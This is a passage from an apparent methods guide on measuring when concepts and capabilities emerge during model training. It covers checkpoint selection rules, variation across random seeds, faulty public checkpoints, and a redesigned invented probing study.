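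Measuring both ends of the jump again on new examples removes the chance error from the original examples, but it can't show whether the jump is typical of how the model learns or specific to that run. Testing that requires fixing the window and the criterion, then training new runs to see whether the change appears again. Adding checkpoints within an equal number of gaps chosen without looking at the scores would also provide a useful comparison.

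Kumar and Sankaranarayanan (2026), in *Flat Loss, Evolving Features*, distinguished training windows fixed in advance from those chosen afterwards. They trained small networks on modular addition (adding numbers that wrap around, like hours on a clock) to test whether a network can keep learning while its training loss stays nearly flat. For networks with one hidden layer, they fixed the window at steps 4,500 to 12,000 before starting 20 new runs. In every run, the training loss varied by less than 8% over this window while accuracy on new sums rose from zero to above 90%.

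For deeper networks on larger problems, they fixed the criterion in advance but chose each window after seeing the run. Nearly all the new runs met this criterion, but few met the stricter joint criterion that networks on the smallest problem had usually passed. The evidence from the fixed window is stronger because a long run contains many possible windows, so one chosen afterward is more likely to qualify. Fixing the criterion still helps because it stops the researcher from also adjusting the definition of success.

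### Checkpoints chosen by a fixed rule

Two runs can be at different points in their development at the same step, so step numbers are not always a good basis for choosing checkpoints. In *Response-Relevant Information Is Not Sufficient for Neural Training-State Equivalence*, Truong (2026) trained a one-layer transformer on addition modulo 97 and selected checkpoints by the condition of the network instead. To study when two checkpoints count as being in the same training state, Truong disturbed the training of both and compared how they responded.

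Truong used five pairs of pilot runs to develop the selection rule, fixed it, and then trained ten new pairs. The two runs in a pair had the same random start and data but different weight decay, a setting that shrinks the weights at every step. The selection worked as follows:

1. Scan each 30,000-step run every 100 steps, recording the losses, accuracy, size of the weights and a digital fingerprint of the network. Save no weights.
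2. Discard everything from the first time test accuracy reaches 0.95, and everything whose weight size is still within 5% of its starting value.
3. Divide the remaining scan points into a three-by-three grid by weight size and training loss.
4. In each cell of the grid, take the point from each run that is closest to the centre.
5. Keep only cells with at least three random starts for each setting of weight decay.
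6. Retrain each run from its seed and save the weights only at the chosen steps. Stop if the fingerprint, loss or weight size differs from the scan.

This produced 145 checkpoints, of which 114 were in the six cells that met the fifth condition. The scans covered about 6,000 network states, so Truong saved fewer than 3% of them. However, Truong had to train every run twice. That is practical for a one-layer transformer but not for a large language model, and large-scale training may not repeat exactly, as Ai2 warns about its OLMo rerun. Developers of large models would do better to save more checkpoints during the first run.

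Under the second rule, which uses first passage, a run counts as past the transition from the first time it reaches 0.95 accuracy, whatever happens later. A rule based only on current accuracy would have readmitted some late checkpoints, because runs sometimes dropped back below 0.95 long after learning the task. In the new runs, the choice between the two rules changed the status of 47 scan points.

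First passage has the opposite weakness, since one brief crossing excludes the rest of the run. That was acceptable for Truong, who wanted to be sure of excluding trained networks. A study that dates when a concept appears permanently should require the score to remain above the threshold.

The selection rule did not use the responses Truong would measure, so it could not favour checkpoints that gave a clean result. Truong then tripled the weight decay for 200 steps and measured the effect on test loss 500 steps after the increase began. Differences between checkpoints accounted for 93% of the variance, and differences between repeats of the same checkpoint accounted for the other 7%. After 2,000 steps, the checkpoints' share fell to 53%.

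This main result comes only from the new runs, so it is fairly convincing for this small network. Later parts of the study combine pilot and new runs, and Truong calls the whole design "development-informed" because the pilot runs led to several changes. Other studies of emergence could usefully adopt the same label.

### Variation between training runs

A single training run shows when an event occurred only in that run, however many checkpoints are sampled. The random seed determines a run's initial weights and often the order or grouping of its data, and changing it can shift when the event occurs or prevent it. *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* reports that Pythia 160M and 410M learned to repeat a sequence of numbers with all ten seeds, but at different training steps. With some seeds, smaller models never learned to do it.

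Leaving out the seeds that never learn a task makes the capability seem to emerge earlier than it does. Suppose five of ten runs learn a task at steps 20,000, 40,000, 60,000, 80,000 and 100,000, and the other five have not learned it by step 143,000. The average of the known steps is 60,000, but only three of the ten runs had learned the task by then. A better summary is that half of the runs learned the task by step 100,000.

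Van der Wal and colleagues made this kind of comparison much easier by training nine new runs at each of five Pythia sizes, from 14 million to 410 million parameters. With the original runs, there are now ten seeds per size, all with the same 154 checkpoints. Their probe scores on seven linguistic tasks, such as parts of speech and sentiment, followed similar curves across seeds, starting to improve at about step 1,000 and mostly levelling off by step 10,000.

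They also divided each run into states using a hidden Markov model, a statistical method that sorts a sequence of measurements into a few recurring conditions. The measurements were statistics of the weights, such as their size and variance. The table gives the average step of each change of state and its spread across seeds:

| Model | First change | Second | Third | Fourth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
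| 14M | 5,000 ± 700 | 38,000 ± 3,500 | 72,000 ± 2,200 | 108,000 ± 2,700 |
| 70M | 6,000 ± 600 | 28,000 ± 3,100 | 58,000 ± 3,300 | 94,000 ± 2,500 |
| 160M | 2,000 ± 0 | 18,000 ± 800 | 61,000 ± 1,500 | 100,000 ± 1,600 |
| 410M, without two outliers | 18,000 ± 22,600 | 35,000 ± 24,100 | 73,000 ± 20,900 | 114,000 ± 4,900 |

In the smaller models, one run would be a good guide to the others. In the 410-million-parameter model, the spread across runs in the timing of the first change is larger than the average, even after the researchers excluded the two runs with loss spikes. Two runs of that model could differ by tens of thousands of steps in when the change occurs.

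The checkpoints around the change in Pythia 160M are 1,000 steps apart, so the step at which it happened could differ between runs by almost that much, despite the ± 0. The number of changes follows from the researchers' choice of five states, because a run that passes through each state once has four changes. They also fitted the states to all checkpoints together, which makes this a joint design in which late training can affect an early boundary.

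The number of runs needed depends on the claim. A 95% confidence interval for the average date extends 2.5 standard deviations either way with three runs, but only 0.7 with ten. Aoyama and colleagues used three seeds for each of six training set-ups and still found narrow intervals for the emergence of induction heads, so those dates must have varied very little. Five runs with the same order are suggestive evidence that one event generally precedes another. If both orders were equally likely, all five runs would agree about 6% of the time, and six would agree about 3%.

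Each run should contribute a range of dates instead of a single date. Wang and colleagues' half-interval rule for ties is a useful precaution, but a lenient one. A peak seen at one checkpoint could lie anywhere between the checkpoints on either side, and the steepest rise could be anywhere between the two checkpoints that show it. For a single layer, the order is certain only if the two dates are at least one and a half checkpoint intervals apart, which on their grid is a factor of about 2.8 in steps. Averaging over layers should reduce the error, but only if the layers don't all share it.

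### When only public checkpoints exist

Most researchers can't add checkpoints to a large model's run, so the simplest improvement is to use every public checkpoint near the event, including the two that Xu's main series for Pythia skips. If the concept is already present at the first checkpoint, they can report only an upper limit on when it appeared.

Public checkpoints can also be faulty. *Measuring Structured Predictability in Neural Training Dynamics* (2026) reports that the released Pythia 1B checkpoint for step 116,000 is wrong, and excludes every measurement that depends on it. In a study of emergence, such a checkpoint could make the model appear to lose a concept suddenly and then recover it. Comparing each checkpoint's prediction loss with that of its neighbours should catch the worst cases.

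Researchers can use a smaller model to help decide which checkpoints to examine in a larger one. Van der Wal and colleagues found that probe scores in different Pythia sizes followed almost the same course, with an average correlation of 0.99. This supports using a small model as a pilot, but it doesn't show that changes happen at the same training step in both models. Two curves that both rise and level off will correlate strongly even if one rises a few thousand steps later.

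Retraining only the early part of a run is often feasible. The first 2,000 steps of Pythia, for example, are 1.4% of the total. *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* reports an experiment that trained new 160-million-parameter models with Pythia's recipe for 5,000 steps and tested them every ten steps. The experiment used a different dataset because the original was no longer available. Dates from such a run apply only to that run, but its closely spaced measurements can show whether the score tends to rise once or to fluctuate, and so whether bisection is safe on the public checkpoints.

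### An invented study, redesigned

Suppose researchers use five checkpoints to study when a 24-layer language model begins to represent whether a character in a story is lying. They find that layer 18 gives the best score on the final checkpoint, so they train a probe there and run it unchanged on the other four. They date emergence to the first checkpoint where the probe reaches at least 90% of its final score. The probe scores 93% on the final checkpoint, which puts the threshold at 83.7%, and they report that "the concept of lying emerges suddenly at step 80,000".

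The redesign tests when any layer first encodes the difference in a form that a linear probe can decode. The researchers fix the threshold at 75%, well above the 61% for a classifier using only words and the 57% for an untrained network, and require the score to stay there for 4,000 steps. They write new stories, using 1,500 to train the probes, 500 to select the layer and 1,000 to measure the result, with different vocabulary in each set. Then they refit probes at every layer of the same five checkpoints.

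| Step | Frozen probe, layer 18 | Refitted probe, layer 18 | Refitted probe, best layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 50% | 56% | 58% (layer 9) |
| 10,000 | 53% | 62% | 80% (layer 9) |
| 40,000 | 58% | 70% | 83% (layer 11) |
| 80,000 | 86% | 87% | 88% (layer 17) |
| 143,000 | 93% | 92% | 92% (layer 18) |

At step 40,000, the original method underestimated probe accuracy by 25 points. Refitting the probe recovers 12 of those points, and probing other layers recovers the other 13. Accuracy for the concept passes 75% between steps 1,000 and 10,000, long before the training step reported in the published study.

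That gap has only eight public checkpoints, so the researchers measure them all instead of bisecting. The best-layer score is 71% at step 5,000, 74% at step 6,000, 76% at step 7,000 and 79% at step 8,000. The standard error is about 1.4 points, so the true scores at steps 6,000 and 7,000 could each be above or below the threshold. They therefore give the date as between steps 5,000 and 8,000.

They also test whether the change happened "suddenly" by measuring layer 18 at step 60,000. A refitted probe scores 79% there, about halfway between its scores at steps 40,000 and 80,000, which rules out a single jump.

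Finally, they apply the same rule to four more runs with different seeds. The intervals are 4,000 to 7,000, 5,000 to 8,000, 6,000 to 9,000 and 7,000 to 10,000. In three of these runs, the best layer later moves towards the output, as it did in the first run. In the fourth, it stays at layer 10.

The redesign takes 66 checkpoint measurements instead of 5, plus the four extra training runs. The researchers can now report that, in five runs, a linear probe could first identify lies in unfamiliar stories at some point between steps 4,000 and 10,000, and that in four of the five, the clearest signal later moved to a layer nearer the output. Without the extra runs, they could still report that the probe first identified these lies between steps 5,000 and 8,000 in the one run they studied.
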